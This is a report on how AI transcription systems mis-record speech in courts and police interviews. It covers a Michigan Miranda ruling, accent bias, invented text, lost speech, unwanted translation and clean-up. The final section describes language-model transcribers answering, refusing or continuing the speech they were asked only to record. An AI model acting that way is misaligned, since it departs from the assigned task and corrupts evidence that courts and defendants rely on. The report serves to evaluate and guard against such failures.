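In a federal case in Michigan, a substituted word in an AI-generated transcript made a suspect's question about a lawyer look like a demand for one. eDiscovery Today's *AI Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Two detectives from the city of Taylor interviewed the suspect, Smith, on 1 August 2025, the day after his arrest. Prosecutors later charged him with sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography.

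After a bathroom break, the detectives gave Smith a printed copy of his rights and had him initial each one. One detective began to read the rights aloud. Smith later asked the court to exclude his statements from this interview, along with evidence police obtained by entering his home without a warrant.

The government had given the defence and the court an AI-generated transcript to make the recording easier to follow. No court reporter had checked it. In the transcript, Smith said, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg also listened to the recording and found it clear that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

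The two sentences differ in one word out of eight, an error rate of 12.5%. In an hour-long interview of perhaps 9,000 words, the same error would add about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. "But" and "Do" are both short and often unstressed, which may explain the mistake. The remaining words read naturally as a statement after "But".

The difference matters because American police must tell suspects in custody that they have a right to a lawyer during questioning (*Miranda v. Arizona*, 1966), and must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for one (*Edwards v. Arizona*, 1981). They may not resume until a lawyer is available or the suspect restarts the conversation.

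In an opinion by O'Connor (1994), the Supreme Court later held in *Robert L. Davis v. United States* that a suspect must speak clearly enough for a reasonable officer to understand the words as a request for a lawyer. If an officer would understand only that the suspect *might* want one, questioning can continue.

Naval investigators suspected Davis, a sailor, of a killing. About an hour and a half into the interview he said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The agents asked what he meant, and he told them he didn't want one. About an hour after a short break he said, "I think I want a lawyer before I say anything else," and they stopped. The Court held that the first remark was not a request for a lawyer. O'Connor reasoned that officers need a rule they can apply on the spot, without having to guess what a suspect wants and losing the evidence if they guess wrong. The Court called clarifying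 questions good practice but did not require them.

Smith's actual question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?", is ambiguous, like Davis's first remark, because someone who asks it may or may not want a lawyer. "But I need to have an attorney here" is much closer to Davis's second remark, and the "But" sounds like an objection to going on. If Smith had said that, the defence would have had a strong argument that the detectives had to stop questioning him and that the court should exclude his later answers.

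On 15 June 2026 Berg ruled that Smith had not unambiguously asked for a lawyer and had knowingly and voluntarily waived his rights. The judge refused to exclude the statements or the other evidence.

The transcription error in *Smith* did not affect the result, because the recording still existed and was clear at the decisive point, and the judge listened to it. The error also helped the defence, which gave prosecutors a reason to look for it. An error that helped the prosecution would be easier to miss. In a hypothetical case, a suspect says "But I need to have an attorney here" and the software writes "Do I need to have an attorney here?" A defence lawyer who read only the transcript might see nothing to challenge.

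Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that the law is the bigger problem, because courts have made the right to a lawyer too hard to invoke. O'Connor accepted that requiring a clear request could disadvantage suspects who want a lawyer but don't ask clearly because they are afraid or lack the linguistic skill. Those suspects' exact words matter a great deal.

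### Accent and dialect

Speech recognition makes more errors for some speakers than for others. In the best-known older study, Koenecke and colleagues tested five widely used systems in 2020. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers (reported in Loakes, 2022, *Does Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) Have a Role in the Transcription*). Those systems are now out of date, so the figures don't show how large the problem is today.

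The most recent evidence suggests the gap has not closed. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two features of that dialect: leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he home" for "he's home", and shortening a group of consonants, as in "tes" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening the consonants mainly affected the word that contained them.

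Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not shrink. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that a new model is more accurate for everyone, even though speakers of the dialect remain at a disadvantage.

The two features could also affect testimony differently. If the software writes "he is home" for "he home", the error rate rises but the meaning stays the same. Shortened consonants can make "passed" sound like "pass", so an error could make a past event appear to be in the present. Neither example comes from the study, which measured errors but not their legal consequences.

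British research has found that the kind of error, as well as the number, differs between accents. In Harrington's 2023 tests of three commercial systems, most errors for speakers of Standard Southern British English were deletions (missing words), while most for West Yorkshire speakers were word substitutions. In one case the software transcribed "a bit of dessert" as "a bit of Giza". A West Yorkshire speaker's transcript could therefore have the same error rate as a Standard Southern speaker's but contain more words that the speaker never said.

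Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, reports tests in which error rates ranged from 13.9% for the best system, with southern speakers and studio-quality sound, to 42.5% for the worst, with West Yorkshire speakers and added noise. Accent accounts for only part of that difference, because the system and the sound quality also changed.

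Serditova, Tang and Steffens found in 2025 that most errors in automated transcripts of Newcastle English came from pronunciation, such as the accent's vowels and its glottal stops, the catch in the throat that can replace a "t". Harrington and colleagues, who summarise that study, attribute many such errors to a shortage of similar speech in the training data.

Vocabulary can also cause errors that change the meaning of testimony. Nine of the thirteen men in the study by Harrington et al. had a Punjabi language background, and some talked about Sikh life. The software transcribed "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, correctly in one of three instances. It turned "Gurmukhi", a script for writing Punjabi, into "good monkey", and "Akalis", a Sikh term, into "colleagues". "Good monkey" is obviously an error, but "colleagues" could pass unnoticed in a statement about who attended a meeting.

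A group's average transcription accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy for any one speaker in it. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, found that accuracy varied among the same thirteen men. Hesitations and imprecise pronunciation help to explain the extreme cases, though the features interact in complex ways. In an older test, which Loakes (2024) also describes, Harrington and Hughes found error rates from 11.2% to 33% among 99 speakers with the same accent. Of the features they examined, only speaking speed predicted the error rate.

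In the Irish courts' own test, however, poor audio reduced accuracy more than regional accents did. That may well hold for Irish accents in Irish courtrooms, but the test does not show that it holds for an asylum appellant or a speaker of African American English. A court would need error rates for people who speak like those who appear before it, and would still have to check accuracy for the individual witness.

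### Indistinct audio

Covert recordings are much harder to transcribe than any of the material above. Lawyers often asked Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, whether software could do it, so she tested it. Nobody knows for certain what the speakers said in real covert recordings, so Loakes instead used 44 seconds of a band rehearsal that a phone had captured and streamed online. One woman and three men talk over each other and over instruments, at varying distances from the microphone. Loakes had the video, and one of the speakers confirmed the 116-word reference transcript.

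For comparison, Loakes used a clear eight-second recording of one woman introducing herself. In the first test, published in 2022, a commercial product called Descript recognised about 96% of the clear recording but only two or three words of the rehearsal.

The second test used eight systems, including Whisper, between March and August 2023. Several transcribed the clear recording almost perfectly, but the results for the rehearsal were much worse. The table gives four of the rehearsal results, with the numbers of right and wrong words calculated from the percentages Loakes reports.

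| System and date | Words written | Right | Wrong | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, June 2023 | 80 | 58 | 22 | 50% |
| Descript, August 2023 | 59 | 31 | 28 | 73% |
| Whisper, March 2023 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 82% |
| Sonix, 2023 | 53 | 20 | 33 | 83% |

Word error rate does not distinguish between missing words and false ones. Whisper's March transcript left out most of the conversation, including everything the men said, but contained no false words. Sonix's transcript had almost the same error rate and 33 false words. Whisper's June transcript had the lowest error rate of all, yet more than a quarter of its words were wrong. A transcript with large gaps is of little use to a court, but one with invented content could do harm.

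Some of the wrong text was fluent but had nothing to do with the rehearsal. A band member asked, "You gonna give us a hand signal or tell us what you do", which Sonix transcribed as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?" In a real covert recording, an investigator might take that sentence as evidence of a pending legal case. Sonix did warn that accuracy might be low, and Google's system rejected the file, both of which are more useful to a court than an unreliable transcript with no warning.

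The output also changed with the file format and the date. In August 2023, Whisper correctly transcribed a question about "another big drum fill" from an uncompressed file. It transcribed the same question from a compressed copy as "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" The August attempts contained more words than the June ones but had slightly higher error rates, so a newer version was not necessarily more accurate. The prosecution and defence could get different transcripts from different copies of the same recording, even if neither side had altered anything.

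People find this recording difficult too. When Fraser, Loakes and others gave part of it to 40 transcribers, the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of the material right. Whisper's best attempt was roughly level with the weakest of those 11, although the comparison is loose because the excerpts and scoring may differ. Loakes concludes that courts should rely on careful, systematic human transcription for such audio. The results support using a careful, systematic method more than they support using humans, since most of the human transcribers also did badly.

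Loakes tested the systems on one short recording in which noise, distance and overlapping voices occur together, so the results cannot show which caused the most errors. The systems also date from 2023, and software has improved since, so it would be wrong to quote 50% as the error rate of a current product on indistinct audio.

We do not yet know how much better the 2025 and 2026 systems are on this kind of recording. The general rankings do not show this, because a system can improve greatly on clear speech and still fail on recordings from a hidden microphone. The body-camera results from Reid and colleagues are more encouraging about wording, but police wear those cameras openly and usually stand close to the people speaking to them. Harrington and colleagues cite research from 2026 that still treats overlapping voices and distance from the microphone as causes of error.

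A better score in a future test would help a court choose software, but it would not show whether a particular covert recording had been transcribed correctly. Calculating an error rate requires a reliable reference transcript, which the parties to a dispute over a recording do not have.

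## Text without speech and speech without text

A transcript can also contain sentences that nobody spoke, or leave out clearly audible speech. Researchers call the invented text a hallucination. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) calls the two failures "false alarm" and "missed speech", and points out that word-level errors alone cannot reliably reveal either. In an error count, both look like ordinary extra or missing words.

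### How silence becomes a sentence

Suppose a detective asks a question and the suspect says nothing for twenty seconds. The recording still contains sound, such as ventilation hum or a creaking chair. The encoder turns that sound into numbers as usual, but they provide little evidence for one word over another, so the decoder mostly produces text that was common in training.

The phrases Whisper typically invents fit this account. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, merged four public lists of them into one with 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. "Thank you for watching" appears repeatedly, as do its Malay equivalent and the Russian for "to be continued". This is probably because many of the training transcripts were video captions, which often end with such phrases while music plays.

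The sound sometimes influences the transcript too. In examples from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), Whisper transcribed a car horn as "the train is coming up", but a jackhammer as "thank you".

As a safeguard against this, OpenAI's software discards the text if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is above a threshold, normally 0.6. But the estimate comes from the same decoder that writes the text, so both can be wrong at once. Some installations also lack the safeguard. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for this threshold.

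### How often Whisper invents text

The best-known early evidence is *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran more than 13,000 short clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, which holds recordings of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and of a comparison group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they described violence.

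In one example from Koenecke et al., a speaker described a boy who was going to "take the umbrella". Whisper transcribed that correctly, then added several sentences, including one in which he "killed a number of people". Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer stretches without speech, which are a symptom of aphasia.

The rates are far higher on recordings with no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on many kinds of sound and found that it produced the same phrases repeatedly. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also cite this figure, and in their own tests the same model produced text for 44% of clips of everyday sounds and 76% of clips of city noise.

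These percentages depend heavily on the settings and on how researchers count. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, or 100% if a lone full stop also counts. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed only the no-speech threshold of a medium-sized Whisper model. They measured invented text on three collections of non-speech sounds and lost speech on clips of people reading audiobooks.

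| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips with invented text | Speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |

Two suppliers could therefore both truthfully say that they use Whisper, while one product invents text three times as often as the other.

### Inventions in real speech

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test whether systems invent text while someone is talking, which tests on silence and noise can't show. They ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia systems on 119 hours of company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. All seven systems had low error rates on the Open ASR Leaderboard in June 2025. The researchers then selected the segments on which the systems disagreed most, because disagreement suggests difficult audio.

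Ten paid annotators listened to these segments and marked any text that sounded nothing like the audio. They excluded clips without speech. Two people marked each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, scoring 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The finished dataset has 3,611 clips.

All seven systems invented text. The share of clips affected ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, the system in the York study of British accents, to 43.8% for Whisper large-v2. The researchers chose hard audio, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Parakeet, one of the Nvidia systems, is a transducer with no task setting, yet it invented text in 33.7% of clips. A court therefore can't rule out invented text by choosing a system that can only transcribe.

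The systems also invented many of the same phrases. On average, a system's ten most common invented phrases accounted for 55% of its inventions. "Okay", "yeah" and "thank you" were in every system's top ten, and "yes" was in all but one. GPT-4o mini, a language model, rated more than a quarter of each system's inventions as severe. It presumably rated most of the short fillers as minor, which is reasonable for an earnings call, but in a police interview an invented "yeah" after "Did you hit him?" would read as an admission.

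The researchers also tested whether software could detect the inventions in Whisper large-v3's transcripts.

| Detector | Inventions caught | Alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, given the correct text | 62.6% | 30.1% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the correct text | 35.7% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Decoder activity, one layer | 49.1% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| Seven text scores combined | 64.3% | 48.7% | 55.4% |
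| Decoder activity, three layers | 58.5% | 53.9% | 56.1% |

Even the best of these detectors missed about four in ten cases of invented text, and nearly half its alarms were false. The two language models are well behind current ones, so newer models might do better. But they and most of the text scores need a correct transcript for comparison, and a court that had one wouldn't need the detector. Only the detectors that use the decoder's activity could work on a new recording. These did better on test audio with added sounds, with an F1 of up to 77.3%, which suggests that tests on artificial material make detection look easier than it is.

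### Where the audio loses its influence

Sayed and colleagues examined two English speech recognisers, a CTC model and a transducer, to find where the text stops following the audio. Each encoder is a stack of 17 or 18 blocks. The researchers bypassed one block at a time, passing its input straight to the next stage, and transcribed 200 recordings in each of seven conditions, such as clean speech, reverberation and a distant microphone. They then counted transcripts of at least four words that shared no four-word sequence with the correct text, along with a few that were far too long.

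Bypassing the final block raised that share by 94 to 99 percentage points in the CTC model and 42 to 88 in the transducer, while bypassing any one of the middle blocks raised it by at most 8.5 points. The encoder's final block evidently converts the sound into a form that the rest of the model can turn into text.

This does not fully explain hallucination, because the damaged models did not produce fluent sentences. A language model classified 354 outputs from this and a related experiment, and labelled none of them as fluent inventions. Bypassing the final block mostly produced garbled fragments in the CTC model and endless repetition in the transducer. Losing the connection to the audio therefore seems necessary for an invention but not sufficient. The undamaged models did occasionally invent text, as when the transducer transcribed a phrase about birds that "look like a dinosaur" as one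 about a woman with things that "look like a diamond sword". The study covers only two models from one toolkit, and no human checked the language model's labels.

In Whisper, the decoder is part of the cause. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the decoder's attention heads one at a time. These heads determine which earlier information affects the next word. Three of the 20 heads accounted for over 75% of the cases of invented text on a collection of city noise. Retraining only those three cut such cases on non-speech audio by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

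### Newer systems

Much of this evidence is about Whisper, which may be unusually prone to inventing text. In a 2024 Fortune article, engineers and researchers said they had never seen another AI transcription tool invent as much. Sonix, which sells transcription, cites a comparison in which five other services produced no comparable inventions on 187 samples. Sonix has an interest in that result, but recent tests partly support it.

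*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several systems on ten clips of silence and background noise, run in October and November 2026. Whisper-1, OpenAI's older hosted model, wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's newer streaming version of Whisper and its GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote nothing for any of them. This is a clear improvement, but ten clips are too few to show that a system is safe. A system that invents text for a quarter of such clips would still write nothing for all ten in about one of every 18 tests.

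Another test found a similar rate, about a quarter, for some recent systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not OpenAI's Whisper model, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of a curated set of noise files, and FunASR for 29.3%. A model trained to recognise when the signal is uncertain produced text for 4.5%. Some current products clearly invent much less text than OpenAI's Whisper did, but a court can't assume that a product does so merely because it is new.

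### Fixes that can remove real speech

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala reduced inventions without retraining Whisper. They recorded the decoder's internal activity on non-speech clips, some of which had led to invented text and some of which had not. Comparing the two groups gave them a few patterns of activity that go with inventions. During transcription, they subtract those patterns from the activity in one layer:

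$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers in that layer, *B* contains the patterns, and *α* sets how much of them to remove. When *α* is 1, the patterns are removed completely. Removing them raises the decoder's estimated probability that there is no speech, so the ordinary filter discards more of the invented text.

The method cut the share of clips with invented text from 31.3% to 2.4%, averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds. A gentler version, which acts only when Whisper assigns some probability to nobody speaking, cut it to 3.7%.

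Both versions of the method also discard real speech. On clear audiobook recordings, large-v3 discarded 10.5% of clips entirely with the full method and 2.9% with the gentler version, compared with 0.04% for unmodified Whisper. The researchers suggest flagging uncertain segments for a person to check instead of deleting them, which would suit a court much better.

Zolkepli found the same trade-off in five versions of Whisper. The version that a Malaysian company had trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words for the fewest non-speech sounds, 9.3%, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

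To fix this, Zolkepli also trained on synthetic recordings of the typical invented phrases, so that the training data included "thank you for watching" as real speech. The best resulting model wrote words on one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, nearly all of which had made large-v3 invent text. It also made more errors than large-v3 across 58 languages, which is a serious drawback for interpreted hearings.

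A simpler fix is to run a speech detector before the model and drop everything it classes as silence. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, a version of Whisper with such a detector had an average invention rate of 5.2%, close to the 4.1% of their gentler method with the same model, and discarded none of the audiobook clips. The detector looks like the better choice on that evidence, but it might discard some testimony, because witnesses often speak less clearly than audiobook narrators.

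### Speech that disappears

Mansoor and colleagues tested the same kind of fix on whispered English. Their installation of Whisper had a word error rate of 10.1% when it received all the audio. When a widely used detector called Silero removed supposed silence, the rate rose to 51.4%, and 44.6% of the words were missing. With a different detector, TEN, the rate was 10.7%. A court's supplier might change the detector in a routine update without changing the speech model's name or version.

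Nothing in the finished text need show the loss. The software transcribes what remains and joins it up, often with normal punctuation.

Mansoor and colleagues compared eleven current systems on 16 whispered messages from one speaker. Four systems left out between 26% and 32% of the words, and the other seven left out at most 3%. Error rates on ordinary speech did not predict this difference. Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate in a quiet room, 7.4% and 7.3%, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispers. Two AssemblyAI models cut off the last three or more words of four messages, and a sentence that ends early can still look complete. In testimony, the lost words could include a qualification such as "I think" or "but I'm not sure".

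The researchers repeated the test with 107 speakers, each reading a well-known passage normally and in a whisper. The same four systems lost 7% to 31% of the whispered words. The test doesn't always show whether the speech model or an earlier processing step lost them. For one system, Qwen3-ASR, the cause was the researchers' own speech detector, and a more lenient setting cut the missing words in the first test from 32.2% to 5.7%. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, but they have published their code and the systems' transcripts.

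### Interviews, body cameras and speech impairments

Koenecke and colleagues measured the link between pauses and invented text in research recordings, so applying it to police interviews is an inference. Zolkepli searched other recordings for long repetitions and for words transcribed where a detector found no speech, which gives some idea of scale. Whisper large-v3 produced one or the other in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.39% of clips from conference calls, 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches and 54.7% of clips from unedited YouTube audio. Interview-room recordings are probably most like the meetings. A supplier that tests only on recordings already cut down to speech would see little of the problem.

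No study here measured how systems transcribe a suspect's silence under questioning, but the tests on room tone suggest two risks. A system without a speech detector may fill the silence with "yeah" or "okay". A system with one may remove the silence, so that the answer to a later question appears directly under the earlier question. Timestamps on each line would at least show the reader how much time had passed.

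Mansoor and colleagues tested distant speech with audiobook sentences that other researchers had replayed in a room. GPT-Live-Transcribe had an error rate of 3.5% on the clean recordings and 8.0% with a distant microphone. The rate rose to 29.4% when a television was also on, and to 84.5% when several other people were talking. Across all the systems, the rate with other people talking was between 38.7% and 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Applying this to body-worn cameras is again an inference. The officer wearing the camera is close to the microphone and the other person may be several metres away, so the software could transcribe the officer's questions but miss some of the other person's answers.

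The evidence on invented text covers only one speech impairment, aphasia. People who stammer may face a different problem, because some versions of Whisper handle repetition badly. Zolkepli tested clips in which a sound or word occurred a known number of times. The model that most often left out the speech did so in 58% of clips. In the worst 5% of clips, a faster version of large-v3 wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as there were. The clips were artificial, not recordings of people who stammer.

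## When the system translates, tidies or summarises instead of transcribing

Speech software can also turn real speech into the wrong kind of text, such as a translation, a tidied version or a summary. Because this text is based on something the speaker said, it usually fits the conversation much better than an invented "thank you for watching". Most of these switches don't require an attacker, since a language setting, a convenience feature or a tendency of the model is enough to cause them. Researchers have measured translation and clean-up fairly well, but there are only isolated examples of a model answering the person on the recording.

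### Speech in two languages

Whisper picks one language for each 30-second segment, even if the speakers use two. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, tested what happens to the other language. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 288 recordings of bilingual people reading sentences that switch once between English and one of six other languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Hindi or Korean). They also ran it on 300 clips of about eight seconds, each made by joining speech in two languages.

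Whisper transcribed speech in the language it had selected almost as well as it did without the other language present. For speech in the other language, the word error rate rose by 22 percentage points for the bilingual readers and by 74 points for the joined clips. Whisper usually translated that speech into the selected language for the bilingual readers, but usually skipped it in the joined clips, writing nothing for it in 218 of 286 clips. The translations are more worrying because the recordings of bilingual readers are closer to real conversation, although the paper gives no count of the translations.

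In those readings the English part was usually the shorter one, so many of the translations were probably from English into the other language. Whisper's training included no examples of translation in that direction. The researchers had also asked for transcription throughout, so a log of the task setting would look correct even when the output was a translation.

In a further experiment, Yanuka and colleagues took recordings in a single language and altered the encoder's internal activity to resemble activity for a different language. Whisper then selected that other language and transcribed in it for 28% of recordings. Some of these transcripts were translations, while others spelled out the original sounds in the wrong script. When the researchers supplied the correct language token, the text returned to the original language, with a character error rate only two points higher than normal.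 Setting the correct language therefore protects a single-language recording well, but no single setting is right for a recording in two languages.

In an English-speaking court, the obvious choice is English. Mansoor and colleagues measured the effect of that choice on 100 recordings, each of which joined a clip in English to one in another language with a short pause between them. The table gives the share of recordings in which one of the two languages went missing, meaning that the system got fewer than a fifth of the words in that language.

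| System | Both languages selected | Only English selected |
|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 50% | 93% |
| Whisper large-v3, run by the researchers | 45% | 87% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 20% | 38% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI's streaming Whisper | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 6% | 7% |

So the same menu option works as a filter in some products and as a mild preference in others. Even two services based on Whisper differ greatly, and a buyer could not predict that from the model's name.

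The text that replaces the lost language also matters. In 50 of the recordings, the other language was Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin. With only English selected, the researchers' own copy of Whisper translated that part into English in nine of the 50 (18%). Deepgram wrote it in Latin letters in 34%, mostly as strings of similar-sounding syllables. Readers would notice the syllables but not the translation, because it reads as fluent English. The researchers point out that a check for missing text finds neither. Nine recordings are too few to give a precise rate, and joining clips from different speakers is a poor imitation of a bilingual person talking.

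A system can also transcribe speech in the script of a similar language. Urdu and Hindi are similar when spoken but use different scripts. Qwen3-ASR transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the Hindi script, although the researchers had selected Urdu. An officer who reads neither language might file such a transcript without realising that the speaker's family could not read it.

Two small examples show that single words and short phrases can switch too. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports that Whisper wrote a pilot's German "Gut" as "Good". The two words sound alike, so someone checking the audio might well accept the transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) examined a two-second utterance that mixed Cantonese, Taishanese and English. More than half of the Whisper models spelled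 out the non-English parts by sound.

Systems built on large language models can also translate when they should transcribe, and they aren't limited to the kinds of translation Whisper was trained to do. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes a model that sometimes started translating when instructed to transcribe. One output was a fluent clause in Portuguese. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

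None of these tests used an interpreted interview, where the consequences could be serious. Suppose an officer asks a question in English, a suspect answers in Arabic, and an interpreter puts the answer into English. If the software translates the Arabic, the transcript contains two English versions of the answer, the first produced by the software. If the software skips the Arabic, only the interpreter's version remains. Readers of an interpreted interview expect to see English, so neither transcript would look odd. A defence lawyer who suspects that the interpreter made a mistake could find the suspect's original words only in the audio.

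### Dialect turned into standard language

A dialect falls between an accent and a separate language, and software may treat it as a faulty version of the standard. The best measurements come from German. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) uses four hours of children's radio stories read by professional speakers in dialects from across Bavaria. A native speaker transcribed every sentence twice, once as spoken and once in Standard German.

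For the dialect recordings, Whisper's output was nearly always closer to the Standard German text than to the dialect text. CTC models, which have no language-model decoder, stayed closer to the dialect. The larger XLS-R model, for example, had a character error rate of 26% against the dialect text and 33% against the standard text. This fits the idea that a decoder trained on written language makes the output more like written language. But part of the difference is only spelling, because these dialects have no agreed written form.

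Blaschke and colleagues then compared the wording of 305 sentences by hand. A dialect speaker may say "Mathilda her coin" where Standard German has "Mathilda's coin". Whisper large-v3 never changed these possessives to the standard form. It wrote the dialect construction or another valid form for 57% of the words concerned, and made errors in the rest. Where the dialect's word order differed from Standard German, Whisper kept a valid non-standard order for 82% of the words and never adopted the standard one. On this evidence, Whisper mostly standardises the sound and spelling of a dialect but often leaves its grammar unchanged.

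Whisper had more trouble with vocabulary, getting 63% of words wrong where the dialect used a different word from Standard German. In about 5% of sentences, the speaker dropped a pronoun or merged it with another word. Whisper wrote the standard pronoun in 40% of these and made an error in the other 60%. In a statement to the police, a pronoun supplied by software may determine who appears to have done something.

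An older evaluation, *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), shows how far such errors can go. In the sentences human raters scored lowest, "small" became "huge", "I" became "they", and a quarter past six became 4.15. The researchers picked these six sentences because they were bad, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

The evidence for English dialects is thinner. Mojarad and Tang showed that leaving out "is" or "are" raises error rates for speakers of African American English, but that does not by itself mean that the software inserts the missing verb. They also cite an example from earlier research in which a recogniser may turn "be comin'" into "became". In this dialect, "he be comin' round" means that he comes round regularly. "Became" loses that meaning and puts the event in the past, and a case about harassment or drug dealing could depend on whether something happened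 once or every week.

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) makes the more general argument that search engines need varied speech converted into a standard form, but human readers do not. The conversion also removes the social meaning that speakers convey through their choice of words. This is an argument about design, not a measurement, but it suggests that a court could sensibly ask a supplier whether the product was built for people or for search.

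### Clean-up

Many products tidy speech on purpose. *Recording for Eyes, Not Echoing to Ears* (2024) defines this task as correcting recognition and grammar errors and making informal speech formal while preserving the content. According to the paper, some fields need every word, such as the diagnosis of patients from their speech. Testimony plainly needs every word too.

Whisper does some tidying without being asked. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), it has no setting to keep or drop words such as "um". An operator can give it a written prompt that makes it more likely to keep hesitations, but the prompt often causes it to invent words. A police force that used such a prompt to get a fuller record could therefore make the record less accurate.

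Much of this tidying is harmless. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) examined 200 utterances in which Whisper's text differed from a human transcript, although a screening method had predicted few errors. In 66 of them, the researchers still considered Whisper's version accurate enough for many purposes, such as when it had "kind of" for "kinda" or "yep" for "yup". But the 66 also include "it's a cupcake" for "it's the cupcake". A suspect who says "I picked up the knife" seems to have a particular knife in mind, and "a knife" loses that.

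Mansoor and colleagues tested two clean-up settings in current products. They compared each transcript with the script the speaker was reading and with a text corrected to match what the speaker actually said, including repetitions and self-corrections. The table gives word error rates for English in a quiet room.

| Setting | Against the script | Against the words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, verbatim | 6.9% | 3.7% |
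| Gemini, clean-up | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, verbatim | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini's clean-up setting looks much better at capturing the message the speaker meant to send and slightly worse at recording the speech itself, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. ElevenLabs does better with clean-up on both measures because its verbatim setting added many words that nobody had said. A court therefore can't assume that a setting called "verbatim" gives the most faithful text.

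These figures probably understate the risk of clean-up in an interview. The speaker was reading prepared messages, which contain far fewer false starts than an account of a frightening event. The corrected text also leaves out fillers such as "um", so removing them was not counted as an error.

Clean-up also made Gemini and ElevenLabs lose a language more often. In recordings that joined two languages other than English, Gemini lost one of them 36% of the time in its verbatim setting and 62% of the time with clean-up on, although the researchers had selected both languages. In recordings that included English, ElevenLabs lost a language 62% of the time without clean-up and 80% of the time with it. A clerk who switches on clean-up to remove repetitions would not expect it to delete an Arabic sentence, and so has no reason to test for that.

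### Models that answer the recording

People on recordings often ask questions and give orders, and a system built on a large language model may respond to them. Kuang and colleagues collected cases of this, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often it happens.

The nearest evidence comes from models working on text. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes a language model asked to correct raw output from a speech recogniser. Given the line "where is the nist hotel", it apologised and said it couldn't answer the question. For a line about someone putting out a fire, it returned nothing. Someone reading a transcript would easily spot an apology but could miss a plausible answer, especially in an interview, where an answer normally follows a question.

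*SpeechMapper* (2026) reports an even simpler test, in which researchers gave a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, correct transcripts and told it to repeat them. It nearly always did, with an overall error rate of 0.1%. But in nine sentences the error rate exceeded 200%, because the model corrected the text or continued it. Some of these were Bible passages, which the model had evidently memorised well enough to continue.

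Police interviews contain familiar passages too. Officers in England and Wales must caution a suspect in set words, and American officers read out the *Miranda* rights. If an officer stopped halfway, a model of this kind might complete the text, and the transcript would then show a full caution when the suspect had heard only part of it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a police force could easily do so by recording a few deliberately incomplete cautions and running them through its software.

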